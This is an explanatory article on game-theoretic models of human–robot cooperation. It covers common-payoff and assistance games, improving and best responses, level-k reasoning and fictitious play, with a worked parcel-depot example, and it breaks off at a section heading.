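# Bounded-Rationality Models of Human and Robot Policies in Cooperative Games

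## What are a cooperative game, a policy and a boundedly rational player?

In a cooperative game, several players each choose how to act, and all receive the same payoff, which depends on their combined choices. Researchers in artificial intelligence use such games to describe a person and a robot working on one task. The simplest treatments assume that the person is perfectly rational, while models of bounded rationality drop that assumption. In the models covered here, the robot still makes the best possible response to the human. The human has limited time, attention and ability to calculate, so she may improve on her earlier choices without necessarily finding the best one, choose with some randomness, or keep making the same mistake. The main questions are how the two act once they have adjusted to each other and how much the human's limits reduce their payoff.

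Game theorists usually say "common-payoff game" rather than "cooperative game", because "cooperative game theory" is their name for a different subject, the study of how coalitions divide their gains. In their game theory course, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the standard example of two drivers who meet on a road and both do well if they choose the same side and badly if they don't. Neither driver gains from the other's loss, so their only difficulty is choosing the same side.

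### Four definitions and one table

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation, possibly at random. "Keep left, and brake if the other car is in the way" is a policy for a driver. Because a policy covers every situation, even a long interaction can be written as a table with one row for each human policy and one column for each robot policy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes the same kind of table for sequential games in general, where each row or column represents a complete contingency plan. Each cell contains the payoff that both players receive, written U(H, R) for human policy H and robot policy R, following the notation of Milli and Dragan (2019) in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*.

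Suppose that a human and a robot sort parcels together at a depot, and that the payoff is the number of parcels ready to leave, in hundreds per hour. The human can sort by size and take whichever parcel comes next (policy a), sort by size but take only the large ones (b), or read the labels and sort by destination (c). The robot can sort by size and take whichever parcel comes next (x), sort by size but take only the small ones (y), or sort by destination (z).

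| | x: by size, any parcel | y: by size, small parcels only | z: by destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a: by size, any parcel** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **b: by size, large parcels only** | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **c: by destination** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The payoff is 0 when one worker sorts by destination and the other by size, because somebody has to sort everything again. It is 10 when both sort by destination, because the parcels can go straight onto the vans. When both sort by size, the payoff is 6 if they divide the work cleanly (b with y) and 4 if both grab the next parcel and get in each other's way. It is 3 if the robot waits for small parcels while the human is also taking those.

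A *best response* is a policy that earns the highest payoff given the partner's policy. If the human plays b, the robot's best response is y, which earns 6, while its other actions earn 5 and 0. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. For example, two drivers who both keep left are in equilibrium. The *optimal joint policy* is the pair with the highest payoff, which here is (c, z) with 10.

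Two cells of the table are equilibria. At (b, y) the payoff is 6. The human alone could change it to 3 by playing a or 0 by playing c, and the robot alone could change it to 5 by playing x or 0 by playing z. At (c, z) the payoff is 10, and any change by one player reduces it to 0. In each of the other seven cells, at least one player would do better by switching. Random policies add one more equilibrium, in which the human plays b with probability 5/8 and c with probability 3/8, and the robot plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. Each player then averages 3.75 from either of the two policies in use and less from the third, so neither gains by switching, although both would do much better at (b, y) and better still at (c, z).

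The best cell is an equilibrium in any game with common payoffs. If one player could gain by leaving the optimal pair, the new pair would give both players more than the highest payoff, which is a contradiction. This argument fails in games with conflicting interests, where outcomes that are good for everyone may not be equilibria. Chu and Halpern (2001) point out this contrast in *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* and add that games with common payoffs always have an optimal pair that uses no randomness.

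The converse is false, as (b, y) shows, and an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves this with a game in which each player has two actions. If both players choose the first action, they get 0; if both choose the second, they get K; if they differ, they lose P. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium for any positive P, because a player who switches alone turns 0 into a loss, and K has no upper limit. Similarly, in the depot game, (b, y) would still be an equilibrium if the 10 were raised to 1,000. Both players have to change at once to reach (c, z), because if the human starts sorting by destination while the robot keeps to small parcels, the payoff falls from 6 to 0. Two players with identical interests can therefore stay at such an equilibrium indefinitely, each playing a best response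 to the other.

### When only the human knows the goal

So far both players could read the whole table. A robot that helps a person usually can't, because it doesn't know what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this ignorance into the game. They called the result a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game; later work mostly says *assistance game*. It has these parts:

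- a set of states of the world, s, with a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot;
- a set of possible goals, θ, of which one holds throughout, and only the human sees which;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) for each step, which depends on the state, both actions and the goal, and which both players receive;
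- a probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen example. The state is the set of ingredients prepared so far, and the goal is either a sandwich or tomato soup. Both players receive 1 if the meal is the one the human wanted and 0 otherwise. The human cannot announce the recipe, a restriction Malik and colleagues meant to represent the trouble people have in specifying what they want.

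An assistance game is still a common-payoff game. A human policy takes the goal as an input ("if I want soup, I start with tomatoes"), while a robot policy takes only what the robot has observed. U(H, R) is the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the goals the human might have, so the robot can know the average payoff of every pair of policies without knowing the human's current goal.

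Because the robot watches the human and then acts for her, each human action both earns reward directly and changes what the robot believes about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The goal θ is the value of a paperclip, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot, which starts out believing every θ is equally likely, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

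A human with θ = 0.49 values two staples at 1.02 and one of each at 1, so she would make two staples if she ignored the robot. A robot that expected such behaviour would conclude that θ is below one half, estimate it at 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Over the whole game, making two staples yields 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so she should switch to one of each when θ reaches 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, one of each remains best up to 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report this equilibrium and use it to prove that acting as an expert who ignores the robot need not be the human's best response to a robot that expects her to act that way.

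What a human's move reveals to the robot can matter even when she sacrifices nothing by revealing it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building game in which two blocks remain to be placed, one by the human and then one by the robot. One goal needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. For a human with the mixed goal, side and top are equally good first placements as far as the structure is concerned, but only a block on top reveals her goal. The ambiguity of a side block is worse for a human who wants both blocks at the side. Suppose the robot assumes that people ignore what their moves reveal, and gives her goal a prior probability b. It expects a side block for certain under her goal and half the time under the other, so after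 seeing one it raises b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, the result is still less than one half and the robot puts its own block on top, so she has no move that gets her the structure she wants.

### Why not assume a perfectly rational human?

Playing the office-supplies equilibrium takes a lot of reasoning by the human. She should make two staples if a paperclip is worth 0.44, but one staple and one paperclip if it is worth 0.45. To find the boundary, she has to work out what the robot will infer from each choice and what it will do next. At 0.45, making one of each instead of two staples gains her only 0.4 on a total of about 51. This game is small, with three human actions and one human move. In general, a human with m possible actions and n possible goals has mⁿ deterministic rules for a single move, or nearly ten million for five actions and ten goals.

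Malik and colleagues call perfect rationality an unrealistic assumption, citing the work of Herbert Simon and of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how people actually decide. The assumption matters in practice because the robot's half of an optimal pair is optimal only if the human plays her half. At the depot, a robot that sorts by destination because a rational partner would do so earns 0 with a human who takes the large parcels, when it could have earned 6 with y. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *AssistanceZero*, for which they trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Any such assistant needs a model of the human. An assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with them, and simulated humans that plan or learn by reinforcement can behave very differently from real ones.

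There are several ways to weaken the assumption. The mildest requires only that each new policy the human adopts do at least as well against the robot's current policy as her last one did. Milli and Dragan adopt this condition because they consider a true best response too much to expect of a person. Another lets her choose noisily, making a mistake less often the more reward it loses; the usual version is called Boltzmann rationality. The most troublesome departure is *persistent irrationality*, a gap between her behaviour and her best response that does not shrink with experience. For example, a sorter might misread the same district code every day, however long she has worked with the robot. These categories overlap, since noise that never fades is also persistent. They still need separate treatment because a proof about a human who keeps improving gives little information about one who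 has stopped.

### The problem left open in 2016

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to compute an optimal joint policy. They imagined a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each of them a policy. The human's policy is a rule from goals to actions. The coordinator's task is a planning problem for a single decision-maker with a hidden state, and optimal play depends on the past only through the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the goal. This problem can still be very hard, but it is far easier than the general problem of two players who each have private observations.

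But no coordinator exists. The optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and robot could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both actors in this way is infeasible in reality, though the solution might help train people to be better teachers. They left how "two independent actors arrive at policies that are mutual best responses" to future research, and in a footnote they deferred the case of several optimal pairs.

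That footnote is important, as an example from Garrido-Merchán shows. Two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One pair learns always to send the first symbol, and another pair learns always to send the second. Both pairs are optimal, but an agent from one pair scores 0 when matched with an agent from the other. The depot example shows a further difficulty that the 2016 wording doesn't address. Policies that are best responses to each other form an equilibrium, and (b, y) is an equilibrium. A process that reliably led the human and robot to (b, y) would therefore be an answer to the question as stated, even though they would score 4 less than they could have.

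Ten years later, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) still described provably optimal learning in these games as an open problem, and gave the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee. In this version, the game repeats and the goal may change each round. The human sees the goal and acts, then the assistant sees the action but not the goal and responds. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe are distinct, are the same.

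In this scheme, the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it observes. The human has to run an algorithm that computes policies for both players from all the goals so far, follow her own policy, and change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. This answers the 2016 question for two programs, but leaves it largely unanswered for a person who improves by trial and error or chooses with some noise.

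## How do the two policies change when human and robot respond to each other in turn?

The human in these models doesn't settle on her final policy in one go. She starts with some policy, the robot adapts to it, she adjusts to the robot, and the robot adapts again. Milli and Dragan describe this alternation with two rules. If H₀ is the human's starting policy, then for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

Rₖ = BR(Hₖ)

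Hₖ₊₁ = IR(Rₖ)

BR stands for best response: U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R) for every human policy H and every robot policy R. IR stands for *improving response*, which requires only that the human do no worse than before: U(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ) ≥ U(Hₖ, Rₖ). A human who changes nothing also meets this condition. Milli and Dragan state this condition for k > 0, but their proof uses it at k = 0, so it has to hold from the first step.

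The rules are stricter for the robot than for the human because a designer can program the robot to search for the best reply to a given model of the human. To best respond while teaching a robot, the human would have to find the most informative demonstration every time, and nobody can program her to do that.

They write that their condition allows for "arbitrary irrationalities", so long as each policy is at least as good as the one before. Within that limit, the human may fall short of her best response for any reason and by any amount. She can overlook options, follow a superstition or stop improving. Suppose she and the robot at the depot both take whichever parcel comes next (a with x), which earns 4. She could switch to b and earn 5. She could also play b four days in five and c on the fifth. Playing c is a mistake and earns nothing, but her average is still 4, so the condition holds.

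If she played c two days in five, the average would drop to 3 and the condition would fail. So a person may break the condition by trying something new or by forgetting a good habit. She may also break it while believing she has improved, because the condition depends on the actual payoff. In an assistance game that payoff is an average over goals, so she can get worse at conveying one goal and still meet the condition if she gets sufficiently better at conveying another.

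### Why the payoff never falls

When the human moves from Hₖ to Hₖ₊₁, the definition of an improving response gives U(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ) ≥ U(Hₖ, Rₖ). The robot then replaces Rₖ with its best response to Hₖ₊₁. It could have kept Rₖ, so the replacement earns at least as much. Putting the two moves together:

U(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ₊₁) ≥ U(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ) ≥ U(Hₖ, Rₖ)

The argument uses no facts about the task, so it holds in every common-payoff game. It needs a common payoff because, with separate payoffs, the robot's gain could be the human's loss, and the two inequalities would be about different quantities. It requires only that the robot do no worse at each turn, which is less than the best response the rules demand. The full best response matters when comparing two robots working with the same unchanged human.

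Suppose the human at the depot starts with a. The robot can earn 4 with x, 3 with y or 0 with z, so it plays x and the payoff is 4. Against x, the human earns 4 with a, 5 with b and 0 with c, so she switches to b and the payoff rises to 5. The robot's best response to b is y, which raises the payoff to 6. Because (b, y) is an equilibrium, the payoff stays at 6, and the two never get the 10 for sorting by destination.

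If the human had never left a, the payoffs would have been 4, 4, 4, which is also consistent with the chain. The chain covers only the pairs that arise when the human and robot respond in turn. If the human still plays a when the robot has already switched to y, the pair earns 3, less than it earned at the start.

### A worked example: may the robot walk on the grass?

Milli and Dragan illustrate the recursion with a game that, unlike the depot example, has a hidden goal. A human shows a robot where it may walk. The robot knows it may use the pavement but has to work out whether it may also cross the grass. It watches the human take one walk and then guesses, and both players want the guess to be right.

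The *literal human*, H₀, acts as if no robot were learning from her. When grass is allowed, she takes either path with probability 1/2, and when it is forbidden, she keeps to the pavement. The *literal robot*, R₀, best responds to her. The *pedagogic human*, H₁, chooses her walk so as to inform the literal robot, and the *pragmatic robot*, R₁, best responds to the pedagogic human. (Milli and Dragan call it the pedagogic robot.)

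To get from one policy to the next, they use the equations of *cooperative inference*, a model of teaching in which the teacher's choice of examples depends on what the learner will infer, and the other way round. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, give the general version, where either player may start out favouring some rules or examples over others. If neither does, the equations are:

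- the belief of robot Rₖ in a rule, after it sees a path ∝ the probability that human Hₖ takes that path under that rule
- the probability that human Hₖ₊₁ takes a path under a rule ∝ the belief of robot Rₖ in that rule after it sees that path

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand sides and rescale them to add up to 1, over the two rules for the robot and over the two paths for the human.

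If the literal robot sees the human on the grass, it concludes that grass is allowed, because she never goes there when it is forbidden. If it sees her on the pavement, it compares the probability of that choice when grass is allowed (1/2) with the probability when grass is forbidden (1). Scaled to sum to 1, these become 1/3 and 2/3, so its belief that grass is allowed drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

The human now adjusts her policy to the robot's beliefs. When grass is allowed, walking on it makes the robot believe so with probability 1, while taking the pavement leaves that belief at 1/3. Rescaling 1 and 1/3 to sum to 1 gives 3/4 and 1/4, so she walks on the grass three times in four. When grass is forbidden, she still always takes the pavement, because walking on the grass would make the robot assign probability 0 to the true rule. She therefore takes the pavement with probability 1/4 if grass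 is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden, so when the robot sees her take it, its belief that grass is allowed falls to 1/5. In the next round, rescaling 1 and 1/5 gives her probabilities of 5/6 for grass and 1/6 for pavement when grass is allowed, and the robot's belief after seeing pavement falls to 1/7.

| Round k | Human walks on grass when it is allowed | Robot's belief that grass is allowed, after seeing pavement | Chance that the robot guesses the rule |
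|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1/7 | 11/12 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/9 | 15/16 |

Let q be the probability that she takes the pavement in a given round when grass is allowed. If she takes the pavement, the robot's belief that grass is allowed becomes q/(1 + q), and in the next round q becomes q/(1 + 2q). So 1/q starts at 2 and grows by 2 each round, and the robot's belief in round k is 1/(2k + 3). As she uses the grass more often when it is allowed, her taking the pavement becomes stronger evidence that it is forbidden.

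The last column assumes, as Milli and Dragan do, that the robot names whichever rule it finds more likely. After pavement, the likelier rule is "forbidden" in every round, so the robot's guesses never change and the whole gain comes from the human. One can credit the robot's sharper beliefs by using Yang and colleagues' Transmission Index, the average probability that the learner gives to the right answer. If we count each player's move separately, the index rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. But the robot isn't best responding under that payoff, because it would score higher by putting all its belief on the likelier rule.

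The human isn't best responding under either payoff. If she were, she would walk on the grass whenever it is allowed, and the robot's belief after seeing her take the pavement would fall from 1/3 to 0 in a single round. Milli and Dragan's drawing of the example shows her doing this, although the proportional equations give a probability of 3/4.

In this example each of her changes is an improving response, but the equations don't guarantee that. Suppose instead there are two paved routes. When grass is allowed, the literal human walks on it 80 percent of the time and takes each paved route 10 percent of the time. When it is forbidden, she takes each paved route half the time. After she takes either paved route, the robot's belief that grass is allowed is 1/6. The pedagogic human's weights are then 1, 1/6 and 1/6, so she walks on the grass only 75 percent of the time, and the robot's chance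 of guessing right falls from 90 to 87.5 percent. She chooses each path in proportion to the robot's resulting belief in the truth, so adding a second paved route makes her choose the grass less often. Applying the payoff chain to cooperative inference therefore requires checking case by case that each change is an improving response.

With the even starting beliefs used here, the procedure amounts to writing the human's starting probabilities in a table and rescaling its rows and columns in turn. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) shows that this converges for every rectangular table, but more slowly when an entry must shrink to 0, as the pavement entry does here. Many models of teaching stop much sooner. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) classify the known models by how many rescalings they perform. Some continue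 until nothing changes, while well-known models of conversation and of robots that infer goals use one or two steps. Wang and colleagues regard the short versions as approximations that are often far from the final plan and more sensitive to errors about the partner. In the grass example, stopping after one round leaves a belief of 1/5, whereas the full procedure brings it toward 0.

### Levels of reasoning

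Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, has a closely related model called *level-k reasoning*. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) give the usual definition in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, a paper on self-driving cars. A level-0 player is non-strategic, meaning she chooses without predicting what the other player will do. A level-1 player assumes that the other is at level 0 and best responds, a level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on. A player's level is therefore the number of successive best responses needed to get from the level-0 policy to hers.

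A best response is also an improving response. When the human starts at level 0 and the players then take turns best-responding to each other, the sequence is therefore an instance of Milli and Dragan's recursion, and its payoff cannot fall.

The level-0 policy must be defined without reference to the partner, or the definition would be circular. Within that limit, the modeller chooses the policy. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, has level-0 players pick every action with equal probability. Milli and Dragan's level-0 human, whom they call the literal human, pursues her own reward with some noise. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) models a person and a robot steering the same machine, and its level-0 human plans as if the robot contributed nothing.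 Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, call level 0 the anchoring policy and note that the right choice can depend on the application.

The choice of level 0 can decide the outcome. At the depot, if the human starts with a, the pair ends up earning 6. If she instead starts by picking a, b or c at random, the robot averages 3 from x, 3 from y and 3.33 from z, so it chooses z, sorting by destination. Her best response is c, and the pair earns 10. But if the robot starts at random and the human replies first, she averages 2.33 from a, 3.67 from b and 3.33 from c. She chooses b, the robot replies with y, and the pair earns 6 again.

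The standard model has both kinds of level 0 at once. At level 1 the human plays b and the robot plays z, and at level 2 the human plays c and the robot plays y. Two level-1 players who meet earn 0, and so do two level-2 players. A level-1 human with a level-2 robot earns 6, and a level-2 human with a level-1 robot earns 10. Each player reasons correctly from an assumption about the other, but the payoff depends on whether that assumption is true. Li and colleagues say they don't fix a level in advance because a level-k policy may do badly against a partner who isn't at level k − 1.

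They prefer a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which a player responds to a mixture of all the levels below her own. The weights may come from a prior guess about the population or from watching the partner. A common guess is a Poisson distribution, which Liu and colleagues also test. With a mean of 1, it gives levels 0, 1 and 2 the relative weights 1, 1 and 1/2.

The payoff chain doesn't carry over to this model, because a robot that responds to the whole population can do worse with a particular human than a lower-level robot would. A level-3 robot at the depot would expect some humans to choose at random, some to play b and a few to play c. Against that mixture, y averages 3.6 and z averages 3.33, so the robot plays y. If the human is at level 2 and plays c, the pair earns 0, whereas she and the level-1 robot she was responding to would have earned 10.

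A player's level limits how far ahead the player reasons, but doesn't account for careless choices. Tian and colleagues include both in a *quantal* level-k model, where each player still assumes that the other is one level lower, but chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. Milli and Dragan's condition doesn't depend on this distinction, only on whether the new policy earns as much as the old one.

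Papers number these policies differently. Milli and Dragan give a human and the robot that best responds to her the same number, so their sequence is H₀, R₀, H₁, R₁. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac raise the level with every reply and write H0, R1, H2, R3. "R1" is therefore the pragmatic robot in the first paper and the literal robot in the second. Milli and Dragan's Hₖ is at level 2k, and their Rₖ is at level 2k + 1. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues also count every reply while they build the policies, but then renumber the human policies 1, 2, 3, so their human policy 1 is at level 0. The numbering here is Milli and Dragan's, except where the text refers to levels.

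### Thinking before one game, or learning over many

The same formulas can describe replies that a player or computer works out before anyone acts, or replies that develop as the two players try each pair of policies and adjust between games. Behavioural game theorists usually mean the first. So do Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, whose robot simulates a literal human, a literal robot and a pedagogic human before placing a block. They prove that, in the limit as both players become perfectly rational, this single round is enough to reach an optimal pair of policies in games where every goal has its own signal and the human can signal without losing any reward.

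Even there the result depends on a small assumption about the simulated robot. In the block-building game, a human who wants both blocks at the side has no winning move if the literal robot initially assigns her goal too low a probability and always acts on its best guess. Both moves earn her 0, so she has no reason to choose the informative one, and an improving response alone would let her choose either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore let the simulated literal robot choose with a little noise. Placing a block at the side is then slightly better for her, which is enough for a perfectly rational human to choose it.

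If the depot pair work out their responses only by thinking, they never receive the payoffs of 4 and 5, because they never carry out the policies that produce them. They do need to start from the same level 0 and stop at compatible depths. If they learn by acting, they receive 4 for a while, then 5, then 6. They don't have to agree on a starting point, because it is whatever the human did first. However, the robot has to learn her whole policy by watching, including what she would do under goals she hasn't had yet, and each player has to keep its policy fixed while the other adjusts. The improving-response condition is more plausible when they learn, because a worker can try a new routine for a week and drop it if it does worse, whereas a person who only thinks has to judge the improvement against a robot she imagines. The worker roughly satisfies the condition, except during the weeks when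 a new routine does worse.

Some models use both processes. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), a teacher gives a learner one example per round. Both first recompute their policies from the learner's current belief about the concept. The teacher then picks an example, and the learner updates its belief, which carries over to the next round. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compute human policies at different levels beforehand. During the task, their robot compares how the machine moves with how each of those modeled humans would have moved it, and responds to the resulting probabilities. It learns which level fits best, but it cannot identify a person who behaves like none of the modeled humans.

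The two processes are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Liu and colleagues had six language models of the GPT-4o generation play 15 small games for 30 rounds each and estimated their levels from their choices. When the prompt included the record of earlier rounds, the estimate rose for all six models, in one case from 0.66 to 1.46. Liu and colleagues conclude that memory improves strategic reasoning, but a player who only adjusts to the partner's last move would also score higher on this measure, without thinking any further ahead.

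## Do the policies converge, and to what?

The chain of inequalities shows that the payoff never falls, but we need further assumptions to show that the human and robot eventually stop changing their policies or that they end up with the optimal joint policy.

The payoff itself must converge, because it never falls and no pair at the depot earns more than 10. The same holds in any common-payoff game whose payoffs are bounded above, whatever mistakes the human makes within the improving-response condition.

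That limit can be low. If the human never leaves a, which the condition allows, the pair earns 4 forever. Their policies have converged, but not to an equilibrium, because she could get 5 by switching to b. The payoff can also settle while the policies keep changing. Suppose the human can take large parcels from either end of the belt and the choice doesn't affect the payoff. She can switch ends every morning while the pair keeps earning 6.

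### Stopping at an equilibrium

To rule out both cases, assume that the human switches to a policy that would earn strictly more with the robot's current one whenever such a policy exists, and otherwise keeps her own. The robot does the same, and they take turns. She still doesn't have to find the best policy, only a better one. If each player has finitely many policies, the process must stop, because there are finitely many pairs of policies and every change raises the shared payoff, so no pair can occur twice. When it stops, neither player can gain by changing alone, so the pair is an equilibrium.

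At the depot, the longest run of improving changes has four steps. It starts at (a, z), where the pair earns 0. The robot switches to y, raising the payoff to 3, and then to x, raising it to 4. The human then switches to b, raising it to 5, and the robot switches back to y, raising it to 6.

Game theorists call this the *finite improvement property*. Monderer and Shapley introduced the idea in 1996 and showed that it holds in all *potential games*. These games have a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. In a common-payoff game, U is the potential.

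Potential games also include some games where the players' payoffs differ. Suppose reading labels tires the human, so she subtracts 5 from her payoff when she uses policy c. At (c, z) she now gets 5 and the robot still gets 10. U minus her private penalty is a potential, so improving changes still eventually stop. But this potential is 6 at (b, y) and 5 at (c, z), so the pair that maximizes it is no longer the pair that gets the most parcels out.

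The players don't need to alternate strictly. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) finds that in potential games, better responses and best responses both lead to an equilibrium when the next player to move is chosen at random. The paper also covers games that are only close to potential games, as when the robot's payoffs differ slightly from the human's. Play may then move among several policy pairs forever, but neither player can gain more from a best response within that set than the distance from the potential game multiplied by the total number of policy pairs. With nine pairs in total and a distance of 0.1, the gain is at most 0.9.

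Convergence to an equilibrium also depends on having finitely many policies. If the human can choose at random, she has infinitely many, and she can keep improving forever without getting close to an equilibrium. Suppose she starts by always playing a, then plays b on 20 percent of days, then 30, then 35, each time going half the remaining way to 40 percent. The robot's best response stays at x, because y is better only if she plays b more than half the time. The pair earns 4, 4.2, 4.3, 4.35 and so on toward 4.4. Each change is a strict improvement, but the pair could have earned 5 from the start if she had always played b.

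Requiring a minimum gain for each change fixes this. If each player changes policy whenever, and only when, doing so raises the payoff by at least 0.1, the depot pair can make at most 100 changes, because the payoff can rise by at most 10. They then stop at a pair of policies from which neither player could gain 0.1 or more by changing alone.

### Which equilibrium they reach

If the human and robot take turns choosing best responses, the depot pair ends at (b, y) with a payoff of 6 when the human starts with policy a or b, and at (c, z) with a payoff of 10 when the human starts with c. If the robot goes first, starting with x or y leads to a payoff of 6, and starting with z leads to 10.

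At the depot, the improving-response condition prevents a human who makes mistakes from stumbling on c and getting the robot to switch too. Suppose she starts from a and mixes in some days of c. The condition doesn't allow the payoff to drop below 4. A day of c earns nothing while the robot sorts by size, and the other days earn at most 6, so she can choose c on at most a third of her days. The robot would then average at most 3.33 from sorting by destination, which is less than it already earns, so it never switches to z. To reach 10 from there, the two would have to accept a temporary loss or change together.

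### When both change at once

It is a strong assumption that a human and a robot take turns updating their policies. The robot might retrain overnight on yesterday's data while the human decides on a new routine for the morning. Each then responds to a policy that the other has just abandoned.

If the depot pair starts at (b, z), it earns 0. The human sees a robot that sorts by destination and switches to c, expecting 10. The robot sees a human who takes large parcels and switches to y, expecting 6. They arrive at (c, y) and also earn 0. The next day they switch back to (b, z), and they alternate between these two action pairs forever without earning anything, even though each always plays a best response to what the other last did. The level-1 and level-2 players in the previous section produced the same two mismatched pairs.

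The payoff chain applies only when players respond in turn, so it does not rule out this cycle. Of the nine possible starting pairs, four lead to the cycle, four lead to (b, y), and only (c, z) gives 10. If only one player had moved from (b, z), the cycle would have ended at once, with a payoff of 10 if the human moved or 6 if the robot did.

Memory can also break the cycle. In *fictitious play*, which Brown proposed in 1949, both players act at once, but each best responds to the partner's average behavior over all past rounds instead of the latest round. From (b, z), the two go to (c, y) in the second round as before. In the third round, the human has seen z once and y once. Against those two policies, a would have earned a total of 3, b 6 and c 10, so she stays with c. The robot has seen b once and c once. Against those, x would have earned 5, y 6 and z 10, so it returns to z. The pair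 then plays (c, z) and earns 10 in every round from then on.

Monderer and Shapley also proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in every common-payoff game. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) restate the theorem in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, specifying that the players' average behavior converges. The actual play can still go badly when the averages look fine.

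The two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. One starts on the left and the other on the right. In the second round, each switches to the side the other was on, so they fail to match again. Each has now seen the other choose each side once. If each driver breaks this tie by going back to the side they started on, they repeat these two rounds forever. Each driver's average choice approaches half left and half right. Two drivers who chose by separate coin flips would be in equilibrium and earn 1/2 per round on average, but these two earn 0 in every round.

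### Games whose state changes

In a long task, the players can learn what to do in each state separately instead of choosing among complete plans. Suppose the belt is either running or jammed. A robot that clears the jam gets no parcels out in the current round but improves later rounds, so the best response depends on future payoffs as well as immediate ones.

Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games*, extend fictitious play to such games. Each player keeps two records for every state s: the average behavior seen there, and an estimate u(s) of what being in that state is worth. In state s, a joint action x gets the score

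f(s, x) = (1 − γ) r(s, x) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, x) u(s′)

Here r is the immediate payoff, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, x) is the probability that s′ comes next. Each player picks the action with the best score against the partner's average behavior in that state. Both then update their averages and move u(s) toward the score of the average behavior.

Suppose γ = 1/2, a running belt is worth 6, and a jammed one is worth 2. Clearing the jam has an immediate payoff of 0, so it scores half of 0 plus half of 6, which is 3. Working around it has an immediate payoff of 3 but scores only half of 3 plus half of 2, which is 2.5, so the robot clears the jam.

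Baudin and Laraki prove that this process converges, with probability 1, to the set of stationary equilibria, meaning equilibria in policies that depend only on the current state. They assume finitely many states and actions, and players who see the state and each other's actions and know the payoffs and transition probabilities. The step sizes for u must shrink, but slowly enough that u can still move any distance. The game must also be *ergodic*, meaning that after some fixed number of steps, every state has a positive chance of occurring, whatever the players do. The belt doesn't meet this last condition if a jam lasts until somebody clears it. A version that updates all states at every step doesn't need ergodicity, but it can only be computed, not carried out by playing the game, because only one state occurs at a time in play.

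Baudin and Laraki's proof must account for the simultaneous changes that kept the depot pair at 0. After n rounds, one more action moves an average by only about 1/n. The gain from each player's best response is therefore of order 1/n, while the harm from both moving together is of order 1/n². Because these harms add up to a finite total, Baudin and Laraki can show that the decreases in u also have a finite sum. Since u is bounded above, it must converge. The scores converge to the same values.

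It remains to show that the limit is an equilibrium. If a player could still gain some fixed amount in a state, that state would keep coming up, and gains of order 1/n would add up to infinity. The payoffs are bounded, so this can't happen. In a continuous-time version of the process, the payoff in each state provably settles on one value, and the policies approach the set of equilibria with that payoff. The players may still drift from one of these equilibria to another.

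The theorem doesn't directly cover assistance games, where the goal is part of the state and the robot can't see it. For those games, one can instead use the table of complete policies, which may be enormous.

### When a smooth payoff leads to the optimum

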